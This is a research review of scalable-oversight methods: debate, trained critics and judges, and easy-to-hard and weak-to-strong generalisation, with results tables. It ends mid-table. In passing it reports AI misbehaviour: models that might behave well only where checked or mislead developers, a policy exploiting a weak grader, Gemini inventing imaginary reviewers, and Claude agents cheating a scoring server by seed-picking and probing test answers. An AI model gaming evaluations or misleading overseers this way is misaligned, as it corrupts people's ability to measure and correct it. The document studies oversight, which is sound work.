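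Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says that sandwiching will eventually fail because developers will run out of experts who know more than the model. One alternative is to insert a flaw into an existing piece of work. The altered version is almost certainly worse than the original, so nobody needs to know how good the original was, and the method could be used on research proposals. The difficulty is making the flaws realistic. At OpenAI, critics trained on inserted bugs became better at finding other inserted bugs. When people used these critics to judge programs with natural errors, they did better on average, but the difference could have been noise.

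### The leap of faith

Radhakrishnan says a model can probably tell the subject people can check from the one developers care about. If it behaved well only where people could check, it could pass every trial and still fail in use. He treats models that deliberately mislead their developers as a separate case and says it's unclear how to become confident that generalisation techniques work on them, though he doesn't regard this as fatal to the approach. An honest model could also treat the subjects differently, for example because a mathematics problem has one answer and a safety argument doesn't.

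Developers therefore still have to make Leike's "leap of faith on generalization", even though the model moves to a new subject rather than to harder questions. Leike expects them to have evidence from other settings, and occasionally to pay for an extremely expensive check of the real task. Developers would not learn from either whether the model's ordinary answers are right.

Leike would rather use generalisation to check models trained in other ways. A developer could train the main model with a method such as debate, then use a second model, trained to extend human labels to new cases, to assess its work. If the two disagreed, people could look more closely. A mistake by the second model would waste some time, whereas a mistake in the reward would change how the main model behaves. This check is weaker if both models come from the same pretrained model and share its misconceptions. Leike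 wants to combine many different checks, so that only a very capable model could keep a lie consistent across all of them.

Carlsmith worries instead that models trained on subjects with clear scores may need to become much more capable before their skills transfer well enough to subjects without clear scores, and that more capable models are more dangerous if they have the wrong aims. He takes some comfort that companies want AI to work on cancer drugs and business strategy, which are also hard to evaluate, so they will probably invest in solving the problem. But the solution may come too late to help with safety.

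Radhakrishnan concedes that easy-to-hard generalisation will eventually also be necessary. He expects it to be needed only after AI has transformed the world, when models may already have done much of the safety research. This postpones the problem and assumes that the research done in the meantime is good.

### How far trained critics carry over

There are more experiments on critics than on debates. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, tested models trained on mathematics to score each step of a solution. A language model wrote 16 solutions to each college-level question. The researchers compared a plain majority vote on the answers with a vote in which each solution counted according to the score of its worst step. With the better of two such checkers, the results were:

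| Subject | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | 67.2% | 4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5% | 61.5% | 2.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | 60.7% | 2.0 |
| Law | 35.9% | 36.3% | 0.4 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | 45.2% | 0.3 |
| Biology | 75.4% | 75.7% | 0.3 |
| History | 49.2% | 49.4% | 0.2 |

The checker helped in subjects that use mathematics but hardly at all elsewhere. Each subject had at most 150 questions, so the gains amount to about seven questions in mathematics and about four in physics. The other checker followed this pattern less closely, gaining 1.7 points in mathematics, 3.3 in physics and 1.3 in law. Neither checker gained a full point in biology, history or philosophy.

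Zeng and colleagues then trained a checker on all 14 subjects in the dataset. In law, it improved on a plain vote by 7.9%, compared with 1.3% for the mathematics checker. But a larger model that had the correct answers labelled the training data. When the researchers removed the answers and the definitions of good and bad steps, the larger model's agreement with their own assessments fell from 83% to 7% on solutions it had previously labelled correct. Training on more subjects therefore helps only if those subjects have known answers.

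Transfer between closely related subjects looks better. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025), checkers trained on mathematics improved code generation by 4% on average, about as much as checkers trained on code. *Critique-RL* (2025) trained a critic on mathematics and had another model revise its answers using the critic's feedback. Accuracy rose from 84.6% to 86.6% on mathematics, and from 21.6% to 30.4% on TheoremQA, a set of questions that require applying theorems. The gain on TheoremQA may be larger partly because there was more room to improve.

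*Critique-Coder* (2025) gives a better idea of what critique training adds. It trained a model both to write programs and to judge whether they were correct. On logic problems, this model scored 6.1 points above the untrained model and 4.0 above a model trained only to write programs. However, these scores measure the model's own solutions, not its ability to criticise someone else's.

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a critic when another model's revised program passed its tests. The critic then chose the better of two GPT-4o answers in 350 cases covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. It was right 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy was comparable to that of stronger models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though its advantage was in coding.

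A low score in a new subject doesn't necessarily mean transfer has failed. *GPRM* (2026), a checker developed for mathematics, scored 0.71 on mathematics and 0.58 on graduate-level science, but six other reward models in the same comparison scored only 0.53 to 0.59 on the science questions.

Critics that reason in words may generalise better than those that only produce a score. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compared the two kinds after training them on mathematics to predict whether a solution in progress would succeed. The critic that reasoned in words had a modestly smaller error on familiar problems and a squared error more than 50% lower on harder competition problems. This is mildly encouraging for debate, because the judge can also reason about what it reads.

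### Debate training tested in other subjects

Two experiments trained models through debates in mathematics and tested them on other subjects. In both, the models read one another's answers and revised their own, and a consensus or majority vote, rather than a judge, decided the result.

Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) came closer to training on debate outcomes in *DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE*. They rewarded a model mainly for giving the answer that several debating models had settled on, without using the correct answers. After training on grade-school mathematics, six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters gained an average of 1.7 points on easy school science, 2.5 on harder school science and 1.7 on common-sense questions. Individual results ranged from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 6.7. The abstract reports an average gain of 5.8% on other benchmarks, but this is the paper's figure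 for GSM-Plus, which also consists of mathematics problems.

The researchers measured these gains against the models before training, so mathematics training without debate might have produced them too. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that training on other subjects without debate transferred to science to some extent, though *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that mathematics training harmed coding.

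*Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a model trained to debate mathematics problems with one trained only to solve them. The debate-trained model wrote several solutions to a problem, then read two of them and answered again. It was rewarded for correct answers in both rounds. The other model trained on the same kind of problems without the second round. On common-sense, medical and preference questions, accuracy after a debate was 73.8% for the debate-trained model and 70.7% for the other.

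About two-thirds of that difference came from the dataset on predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, where accuracy rose from 40.9% to 48.9%. If each question offered two replies, random guessing would have scored about 50%, better than either model. The average gain on the other three datasets was 1.4 points. The debate-trained model scored 73.6% in a simple vote before the debate, so the debate added almost nothing.

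Liu and colleagues also had the models summarise news articles and scored the summaries by how many words they shared with a reference summary. The debate-trained model's score fell from 36.0 to 34.7 after one round of debate and to 32.9 after two. The comparison model's score fell similarly. Word overlap is a crude measure of quality, but these results give no reason to expect debate skills learned in mathematics to improve long reports.

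*Group Perspective Matters* (2026) trained small agents to regulate a debate so that its participants would not simply conform. Agents trained on grade-school mathematics raised accuracy on a test of common misconceptions from 72.0% to 76.0%, while agents trained on question answering raised it to 83.5%. On graduate-level science, the same two groups raised accuracy from 40.0% to 45.0% and 48.0% respectively. About a third of the benefit therefore carried over from mathematics to the misconceptions test, and five-eighths to the science test. The agents' skill may have transferred because they saw only how similar the debaters' answers were, whereas a judge has to understand the arguments.

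### From mathematics debates to research proposals

Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question about their results is whether they transfer to tasks without checkable answers, such as open-ended research and summarising long documents. In their debates, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and it could often redo part of the calculation. A research proposal has no final answer, which may remove one difficulty. Faulty reasoning is itself a reason to reject a proposal, but a judge that finds it in a mathematics debate may still have to solve the problem to see whether the answer is right.

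The judge would instead have to decide how much each flaw matters. Nearly every proposal has some limitation, such as too small a sample or an untested assumption, so a critic rewarded for rejections could almost always point to a real flaw. A judge trained on mathematics debates would have little practice weighing minor flaws against a proposal's merits.

The critic would also need to be better than the judge at telling good work from bad in the new subject, as it was in the pairs that debate helped in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Nobody could measure this directly for research proposals. *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026) reviewed 19 published comparisons of debate and found that critics helped when they could check claims against objective evidence, often by 8 to 16 points. Without such evidence, they tended to invent objections, which the other model accepted.

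Some evidence suggests that critics can be useful on more open-ended work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained critics on code and then applied them to ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. The critics found hundreds of errors, although most of the tasks did not involve code. They also invented some bugs in code, but people working with critics reported fewer invented bugs than critics working alone.

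A long report is also a problem for a critic limited to 150 words, because it might contain hundreds of claims, and showing that one is false doesn't settle whether the report is good. Debating individual claims separately would be more like the mathematics debates, but someone would still have to decide which claims matter and notice what the report leaves out.

The proposer would have to carry over its careful reasoning but not its persuasive tricks. When there was no critic, Gemini added imaginary reviewers to its solutions. It could just as easily add them to the end of a research proposal, where the judge would find it harder to check what they said.

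Nobody appears to have trained a proposer on mathematics or code debates and then tested its research proposals. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment, in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, though it didn't use debate. They extracted research goals from published papers and, for each goal, ten requirements that a good plan should meet. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the plans, and a frozen copy graded them. Only the grader saw the requirements, which made its job easier than the writer's.

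Training on medical goals improved plans for machine-learning research by 15% and plans based on new preprints from eight quantitative fields by 17.5%, relative to the untrained model. On the preprints, the medical model outperformed one trained on papers from those fields. This is substantial transfer between subjects, but the task was always to write a research plan and the grading method stayed the same, so the model could have learned what graders reward in any plan. The results also don't test transfer from a subject with checkable answers to one without them.

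Three stronger AI models, with no human graders, measured this transfer. In a separate test, 25 experts compared plans for machine-learning goals and preferred those from the model trained on machine learning in 70% of comparisons. They found its plans sounder but less feasible. When the AI graders followed the same instructions as the experts, their majority choice agreed only modestly with the experts', scoring about 0.3 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

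The frozen grader could also be exploited. After about 120 training steps, its scores kept rising, but scores from Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, no longer rose with them. The plans had begun to include superfluous details, which may have fooled the weaker grader. A critic might have pointed these out, but Goel and colleagues didn't try one. They used Sonnet 4's scores to choose the model from step 100, and write that human experts would have to do this grading for a frontier model.

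## How far training on easy questions carries over without debate

Debate has to do better than the simpler baseline of training a model on easy questions with correct answers and hoping that it also does well on hard ones. Debate has little to add if this baseline works, but otherwise it must supply what is missing, perhaps more accurate labels for the hard questions or a reward that still favours correct answers to them. None of the debate experiments described so far included this comparison, so evidence about the baseline has to come from other work.

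### Easy examples for hard questions

Two papers from early 2024 made the baseline look strong. Hase and colleagues tested models only on hard questions and asked how much of the benefit of hard training data they could get from easy data:

share recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

If a model scores 50% without training, 58% after training on easy questions and 60% after training on hard ones, the gains are 8 and 10 points, so easy training achieves 80% of the gain from hard training. Like PGR, this share can be high even when the gain is small.

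The main model was Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. In some runs it saw eight or ten solved examples in its prompt. In others, the researchers used 160 questions to fine-tune it or to train a simple classifier on its internal activity. The questions covered school, high-school and college science, trivia, and arithmetic word problems. The share recovered was usually between 70% and 100%. This result held for six human measures of difficulty and one based on models' errors.

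The share depended on how much easier the training examples were than the test questions. On college science questions, high-school examples worked about as well as college ones. The share was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples, though these came from a different dataset, which may account for some of the drop. Results were also weaker after fine-tuning on arithmetic problems, the only dataset in which the model had to produce an answer instead of choosing one.

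Hase and colleagues think that the examples bring out knowledge the model already has, and that this works at any level of difficulty. Ten examples can hardly teach a model college physics. To check that the examples did more than show the format, they also tried trivially simple questions in the same format, and found that the difficulty of the examples still mattered. They couldn't rule out that the model had seen the test questions during pretraining.

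Easy data can even be the better choice. When the researchers assumed that a hard question costs twice as much to label, training on easy questions more often than not gave higher accuracy on hard ones for the same budget. On the high-school and college questions, easy data also gave higher accuracy when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. Debate could reduce the errors in the hard labels, but this would give no advantage over easy data where easy examples already work as well as correctly labelled hard ones.

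### Evaluators trained on easier mathematics

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, suspected that a model's ability to evaluate solutions carries over to harder problems better than its ability to write them. They used the MATH dataset, treating levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. They trained an evaluator on easy problems to score each step of a solution, then used it to score solutions to hard problems, for which they withheld the answers. A judge trained on easy debates would have a similar task, except that the evaluator reads only a solution, without arguments about it.

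They first used the evaluator to weight votes, as Zeng and colleagues later did with their checkers. On a test set covering all five levels, a 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% with weighted voting over 1,024 solutions per problem, compared with 46.0% for a plain majority vote over 256. The advantage over plain voting was larger on the hard levels, which is good evidence that the evaluator remained useful there.

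Picking the solution with the highest score worked less well than weighted voting. Sun and colleagues suspect that picking the top solution relies too heavily on the evaluator's scores, since a solution can come first because the evaluator overrated it.

They also used the evaluator's scores as a reward. The best 7-billion-parameter model reached 34.0% on the whole test, slightly above the previous record of 33.0% by a model trained on all levels. But most of the gain came from the easy problems. The researchers ran the experiment on two sets of training solutions, one with steps labelled by people and one with steps labelled automatically:

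| Training | Easy, human labels | Hard, human labels | Easy, automatic labels | Hard, automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate solutions to easy problems | 28.2% | 12.2% | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| Then reinforcement learning on easy problems, with correct answers | 42.0% | 14.1% | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| Or reinforcement learning on all problems, with the evaluator as well | 45.4% | 14.9% | 53.8% | 16.0% |

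The test had about 260 hard problems. With human labels, reinforcement learning with the evaluator solved about seven more of them than imitation did, and with automatic labels it solved about three more. The difference from reinforcement learning on easy problems alone was about two problems in each case, which could easily be chance.

With a different training algorithm, adding hard problems to the training set lowered accuracy on the hard levels. It was 16.0% after training on easy problems alone and 10.7% after training on all problems, with the evaluator providing scores in both cases. The researchers chose when to stop training by measuring accuracy on 500 validation problems from all five levels, which a developer without answers to the hard problems could not have done.

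Even models trained with the correct answers to hard problems got only 10.7% and 13.4% of the hard test problems right, less than models trained only on easy ones. A model that solves about one hard problem in eight gets few rewards from them, so these models may have had too little to learn from. This makes the reward experiment a poor test of how much an evaluator could help a stronger model. Newer models solve most of MATH, so repeating the experiment would require harder problems.

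Sun and colleagues also tried programming, with introductory problems as the easy set. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 6.0% of the interview-level problems with a single attempt, and 10.7% when an evaluator chose the best of 16 attempts. On the 100 competition problems, using the evaluator raised the number solved from one to three. As with voting, the evaluator helped by choosing among answers that the model could already produce.

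### Ten levels of difficulty

Kordi and colleagues were much less optimistic in November 2025. They divided each of six datasets into ten equal groups by difficulty, which they had calculated from other models' results. They then fine-tuned a model on one group at a time and tested it on the other nine. They used seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, all already trained to follow instructions.

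Fine-tuning helped most when the training and test questions were about equally difficult. On MMLU-Pro, a large set of exam questions, training a 14-billion-parameter model on the easiest group helped with other easy questions, but the benefit shrank quickly from about the middle of the difficulty scale. When the difficulty gap between training and test questions was large enough, models sometimes did worse than before fine-tuning. Training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either.

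On ARC, which Hase and colleagues had also used, fine-tuning changed almost nothing, whatever the difficulty of the questions. On grade-school arithmetic, training on easy questions carried over moderately well for the Qwen models but mostly did not for the Llama models.

Some of the failures may have little to do with difficulty. The researchers had other models' results only for the published test questions, so they had to split those into groups for training. ARC has 1,170 of them, or 117 per group, and the smallest dataset has about 76 per group. Each model went through its group five times. Such narrow training can damage a model that already answers questions well, and that would look like poor generalisation.

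### Whether the measure of difficulty explains the disagreement

Kordi and colleagues think the measure of difficulty explains part of the disagreement. Sun and colleagues used difficulty levels assigned by people, and Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures such as school grade and number of reasoning steps. Because these measures correlate only weakly with how hard questions are for models, a "hard" test set chosen by school grade contains many questions that are easy for a model, so doing well on it may not require much generalisation.

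This can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues got similar results with their measure based on models' errors. Kordi and colleagues mention two other differences that probably also matter. They used ten groups instead of two or three, so they could test larger gaps, and they covered a wider range of tasks. The drop from 74% to 57% with third-grade examples fits their finding that results are worse when the gap is larger.

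The papers also use different baselines. Hase and colleagues compare training on easy data with training on hard data, while Kordi and colleagues compare it with no fine-tuning. If a model scores 70% before training and 71% after either easy or hard training, the first comparison shows easy training doing 100% as well as hard training, while the second shows a gain of one point. Hase and colleagues also used a base model, which may need a few examples to perform at its existing ability. The models that Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned mostly did not need them.

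The training method may also matter. Kordi and colleagues cite work by Pikus and colleagues (2025) in which reinforcement learning on the hardest examples gave the best results. But in the experiment by Sun and colleagues, training on hard problems alone was worse than training on easy ones. Both results could hold if hard problems help only once a model solves them often enough to earn some reward.

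Human measures of difficulty are closer to the real situation in supervision, because developers can train on questions that people can answer, and many of these are hard for models. Their training data would therefore cover a wider range of difficulty than the easiest tenth of questions, which Kordi and colleagues used. But the questions that matter most may be hard for both people and models. Neither paper tested whether training on easy questions is enough for questions that nobody can answer. The results for large gaps in difficulty between training and test questions give the most reason to doubt that it would be.

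### Teachers who label unfamiliar questions

In most weak-to-strong experiments, the teacher labels questions like those it learned from, but a person supervising a stronger model would often have to label unfamiliar ones. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, tested the unfamiliar case by training the teacher on one kind of data and having it label another.

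They began with photographs. The teacher learned from ordinary images and then labelled images degraded in one of 19 ways. In 11 of the 19 cases PGR was negative, so the student ended up less accurate than its teacher. Other image tasks gave these accuracies:

| Images the teacher labels | Teacher | Student | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, as in its training | 54.9% | 66.8% | 74.5% |
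| Wild animals, from new camera locations | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% |
| Tissue samples, from new hospitals | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images, from a different period | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% |

The student recovered well over half of the gap on familiar photographs, but it gained three points out of a possible 51 on the wild-animal images and lost half a point on the satellite images. The ceilings show that the strong model could have learned these tasks from correct labels, so the problem was the supervision.

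Results were better on text. When the teacher judged product reviews by unfamiliar reviewers, PGR for ordinary students was 11% with Llama models and 30% with Qwen models of similar sizes, compared with 31% and 53% for familiar reviewers. The students also had more examples to learn from in the unfamiliar case, so these figures probably understate how much the switch to unfamiliar reviewers lowered PGR. In a test of preferences, the teacher learned which replies were more helpful and then judged which were more harmless. PGR was 22%, almost the same as the 23% for a teacher trained directly on harmlessness.

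Jeon and colleagues improved on these results by combining several teachers. The student first trains on examples where all the teachers agree. Then it learns from a weighted average of their labels and adjusts the weights as it trains. With three teachers, this raised average PGR on the three unfamiliar image tasks from about 2% to 16%. The student usually gave the most weight to the most accurate teacher, without seeing any correct answers. But the method may fail on other data, because Li and Cai proved that unlabelled questions are not enough in general to find the best weights.

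A judge trained on debates in one subject and then frozen would be in a similar position to these teachers. Debaters could help by explaining an unfamiliar question to the judge, whereas the teachers had only the image or the text. The gap between 26% and 60% on the satellite images shows how much room there could be for improvement. But a judge may also be worse at recognising misleading arguments on an unfamiliar subject, so these results don't show that debate would close the gap.

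### Letting the student use its own answers

Another approach is to use the teacher only when the student needs it. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang and colleagues used ARC to train a 14-billion-parameter model to predict whether it knows the answer to a question. For new questions, the method works as follows:

1. If the predicted chance that the model knows the answer is above 80%, the model's own answer becomes the label.
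2. Otherwise the teacher supplies the label, which the researchers adjust slightly towards the labels of similar questions.
3. The student trains on both kinds of label.

With a 1.8-billion-parameter teacher, PGR rose from 45% to 71% on science questions, from 18% to 41% on yes-or-no questions about a passage, and from 21% to 45% on common-sense questions. Accuracy on the science questions rose from 88.1% to 90.6%. The method also did better than the confidence loss on all three datasets, including with a much weaker teacher, GPT-2.

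The results only partly support the researchers' claim that the predictor generalises to harder questions. The researchers measured how often the predictor gave a higher score to a question the model could answer than to one it couldn't. Random guessing would do this 50% of the time.

| Test questions | Predictor trained on the same dataset | Predictor trained on ARC |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 92.1% | 89.3% |
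| BoolQ (questions about a passage) | 85.1% | 79.0% |
| CosmosQA (common sense) | 88.0% | 79.9% |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 73.4% | 63.6% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 69.3% | 47.7% |

The last two datasets are the hard ones for this model. On Winogrande the predictor was still somewhat useful, but on GSM8K it was slightly worse than guessing. A student relying on it there would be about as likely to train on its own wrong answers as on its right ones. The subject changed along with the difficulty, so it is unclear which caused the failure. The test also covered only the predictor. The students were trained and tested on the same datasets, so the PGR gains are not evidence of easy-to-hard generalisation.

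### Methods found by Claude

Most of these methods improve only slightly on simple weak-to-strong training. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for larger improvements. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer, and part of the test came from datasets that neither model had trained on.

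Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Then nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings. They proposed methods, ran the experiments and submitted predictions to a server that returned a PGR. Their best method reached 0.97, and the total cost was about $18,000.

Critic training, one of the four human-tuned methods, uses reinforcement learning to teach the strong model to write critiques that help the weak teacher. It is the closest of the four to debate. Its PGR on chat preferences was at most 0.23, and most of the baselines scored around 0.2, so critiques had no large advantage over training directly on the teacher's labels. Larger models could give a different result, because a model with 0.5 billion parameters may not be able to make much use of a critique, just as the small teacher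 in the experiment by Sang and colleagues could not use the debates.

Several of Claude's methods rely heavily on what the student already knows. One, with a PGR of 0.78, first asks the untrained student which reply is better, using several different prompts and both orders of the replies. It then estimates how often the teacher is wrong in cases of that kind and combines the two opinions. Suppose the student gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher prefers B and is right 60% of the time in such cases. The combined chance for A is

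(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.28 / 0.46 ≈ 61%

so the label still favours A. The student trains on these labels, and its new predictions replace its first opinions in two further rounds. If the student and the teacher share a misconception, this method will reinforce it.

The agents also cheated. Some tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest. Some worked out individual test answers by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected, but the agents could submit as often as they liked, so the method would probably score below 0.97 on fresh data.

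The researchers therefore tried two of the methods on mathematics and code, changing only their settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code for the best method. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code, where the student's first guesses were much weaker. It may also do badly on questions well beyond the student's ability, where those guesses would also be poor.

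Wen and colleagues had less success when they applied the method based on combined opinions to a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, again to predict which replies are more helpful. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as a test of the most effective method, but the full report gives the method they tested a PGR of 0.78, well below the best. The researchers blame the simple way they asked the model for its opinion, which gave only weak preferences. The result is therefore not strong evidence that the best method would fail at this scale, but nobody has shown that it would work.

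### A method that carries over and a model that carries over

For each subject, the researchers trained a new teacher on correct answers and then a new student on that teacher's labels. The results on mathematics and code therefore show that a training method can work on more than one dataset, but not that a model trained on chat preferences becomes better at mathematics. Easy-to-hard generalisation has to be measured on a single trained student.

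Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported both kinds of transfer in August 2026. They had AI agents develop training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. The best methods transferred to models up to 4.7 times larger. The trained models also behaved better on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, though it may not have been harder.

The coding task used by Wen and colleagues did include harder questions. The models trained on easy to medium problems, and part of the test used problems rated from medium-hard to very hard. The PGR of 0.47 appears to cover the whole test, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the student lost on the harder problems.

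A good score on the harder part alone might not have shown that the training generalised either. On mathematics, the agents discovered that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so they could label solutions without the teacher. Wen and colleagues found that such shortcuts also worked on their tests with unfamiliar data, which for mathematics consisted of competition problems. A student that had learned only this shortcut would seem to have generalised from easier problems to harder ones, but it would fail on problems hard enough that the most common answer is usually wrong.

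## Whether verdicts stay accurate with harder questions and stronger debaters

Debate could help most when the test questions are much harder than the training questions, because training on easy questions alone helps least then. But debate can help only if the judge's verdicts stay accurate on those harder questions. Developers would also tend to use their best models as debaters on them, and a judge might cope with harder questions but not with stronger debaters, or the reverse.

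### A weak judge trained on 500 debates

The closest test of a trained judge facing more capable debaters is a 2024 study that fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini to judge debates between two copies of GPT-4o. Unlike in the debates about stories, the judge saw the same text as the debaters, so their only advantage was being more capable.

The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in subjects such as mathematics, chemistry, law and history, with up to ten possible answers each. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet pick the most plausible wrong answer, then had one debater argue for that answer and the other for the right one. The judges learned from 500 examples with known answers. For comparison, the researchers trained "blind" judges on the same questions without the debates, as Radhakrishnan had done with Claude 2.

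Both weak judges were about 6 points more accurate with debates than without them. The training mattered, because an untrained GPT-3.5 that read the debates did no better than the blind judge, whichever model was debating. When the judge and the debaters were versions of the same model, GPT-4o mini seemed to benefit from the debates, GPT-3.5 did not, and the result for GPT-4o was not significant.

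The researchers also found that a judge trained on GPT-4o's debates was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. If this happened because better debaters give the judge better arguments, it would be good news for harder questions. Julian Michael suggested that the judge might instead do best on debates that resembled its training data. Its accuracy would then fall on debates between weaker models because they were less familiar. He would have found the result more convincing if debaters that chose the best of four arguments had also become more persuasive and produced more accurate verdicts, but they apparently had not.

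The researchers replied that the debaters' ratings stayed about the same when an untrained judge decided who won. They also said that training a separate judge on each debater's own debates would give roughly the same graph, but they did not show that graph. It would answer most of Michael's objection, because each judge would have been trained on debates like the ones it judged.

Another possibility is that the trained judge learned to recognise which side GPT-4o would choose on its own. A model probably argues a little differently when it has to defend an answer it wouldn't otherwise give, and 500 examples might be enough to learn the signs. Relying on these signs would raise accuracy on questions GPT-4o answers correctly but fail on questions it gets wrong. Debaters trained to win would also learn to hide them. Comparing verdicts on questions GPT-4o can and can't answer alone would help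 to test this.

### Judges and newer models

A judge trained once and then frozen will eventually have to assess models that did not exist when it was trained. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* measured how much accuracy a judge loses when this happens. The judge reads a question and two solutions by the same model, one right and one wrong, with no debate, and has to choose the right one. It gets credit only if it chooses correctly both times when the solutions are shown in each order.

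The researchers sorted nine models into two groups by how often they solved olympiad-style mathematics problems. The weaker models, which were mostly older, solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the stronger ones solved 42% to 50%. The researchers then trained three models with 8 to 24 billion parameters to judge solutions, using the weaker group's solutions as training data. They trained each model with three different methods, which produced nine judges. All nine did worse on the stronger group's solutions than on the weaker group's, by 0.9 to 6.2 points.

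Some of this loss may come from harder questions. A question enters the test only if a model gets it right on some attempts and wrong on others, and the questions that meet this condition are probably harder for a stronger model. The training data also mattered. Judges trained on the stronger models' solutions scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher on them than judges trained on the weaker models' solutions. Further training on the newer solutions also helped the existing judges. With one training method, it cut their losses by at least half in two of three cases and by nearly half in the third.

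All of this retraining relied on known correct answers. A developer could update a judge this way only while the new models are answering questions that people can check. On harder questions, the judge would have to assess the new models' answers without having been trained on labelled examples of their mistakes.

The researchers also compared judges' accuracy on new solutions to questions they had trained on with their accuracy on solutions to questions they hadn't. Accuracy was lower on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by about 5 points on average and by as much as 10, and the largest judge had the biggest drop. Judges may remember the answers to questions they trained on, so the drop is weak evidence about how well they assess reasoning. For supervision, their accuracy on new questions matters more than the size of the drop.

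Debate could help a judge rely less on familiar solutions, because a critic can explain a new kind of mistake to it. But critiques by newer models may also be unfamiliar to the judge. Repeating the experiment with debates would show which effect is larger.

### Debaters that know more than the judge

Experiments with untrained judges give some idea of how much stronger debaters help. Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that stronger and more persuasive debaters made verdicts more accurate when the judge could not see the text under discussion. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* then tested a wider range of differences between judge and debaters, with tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and reasoning about images. Debate produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy, but stronger debaters improved accuracy only modestly.

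*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) studied how debate results change with the capability of the debaters and the judge. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the debaters' performance hardly changed as they became more capable, while more capable judges gave better verdicts. The researchers find this promising because it suggests that a good judge can withstand very persuasive debaters. It also suggests that, on these questions, more capable debaters were no substitute for a better judge. The same work compared debate with three other oversight games. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that debate worked best of the four at a given capability gap, but that all four worked less well as the supervised model grew stronger.

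In these experiments a weaker model stands in for a person, but the two may respond to arguments differently. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* had people and several AI models judge debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The debates covered little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Debaters had no hidden text, and each gave three speeches of up to 100 words. The researchers had about half of the judges start with a mistaken belief about the general topic, and each person judged only one debate.

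People chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. With a single consultant, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. People learned something from the debates, but they were still wrong about two times in five, compared with half the time for guessing, so a reward based on one verdict would be very noisy.

The AI judges often knew the answers already. When the researchers gave them no starting beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance. In most settings, the AI judges did not improve nearly as much as the human judges did. A person who doesn't know the subject has more to learn from a debate than a model that is already right 85% of the time, so the gap may come from prior knowledge rather than from a difference between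 people and machines.

The researchers also tested whether a debate about one claim helps people judge a different claim on the same topic. Accuracy on the second claim rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which the researchers describe as a benefit that transfers. But the difference was far from statistically significant, so it is weak evidence even for transfer between closely related questions.

Combining several people's verdicts by weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but weighted voting did not significantly help the AI judges. When groups of similar judges discussed the debate, those in the minority who were right gave up their answer more often than those who were wrong switched to the right one. The opposite happened in diverse groups.

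Results were also mostly negative in a more practical setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a 2024 project in which David Rein trained language models on human feedback to debate about code before people with no coding experience. The paper also warns that weak AI judges can mislead researchers, because they may reason about arguments too poorly to give a usable reward. If debate fails with a weak model as the judge, that therefore doesn't show it would fail with a careful person.

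### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tried to explain these mixed results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. These are the figures for their five pairs of models, three of which benefited from a critic:

| Task | Debater, and share it solves alone | Judge, and share it solves alone | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | How often the judge checked for itself, without and with a critic |
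|---|---|---|---|---|
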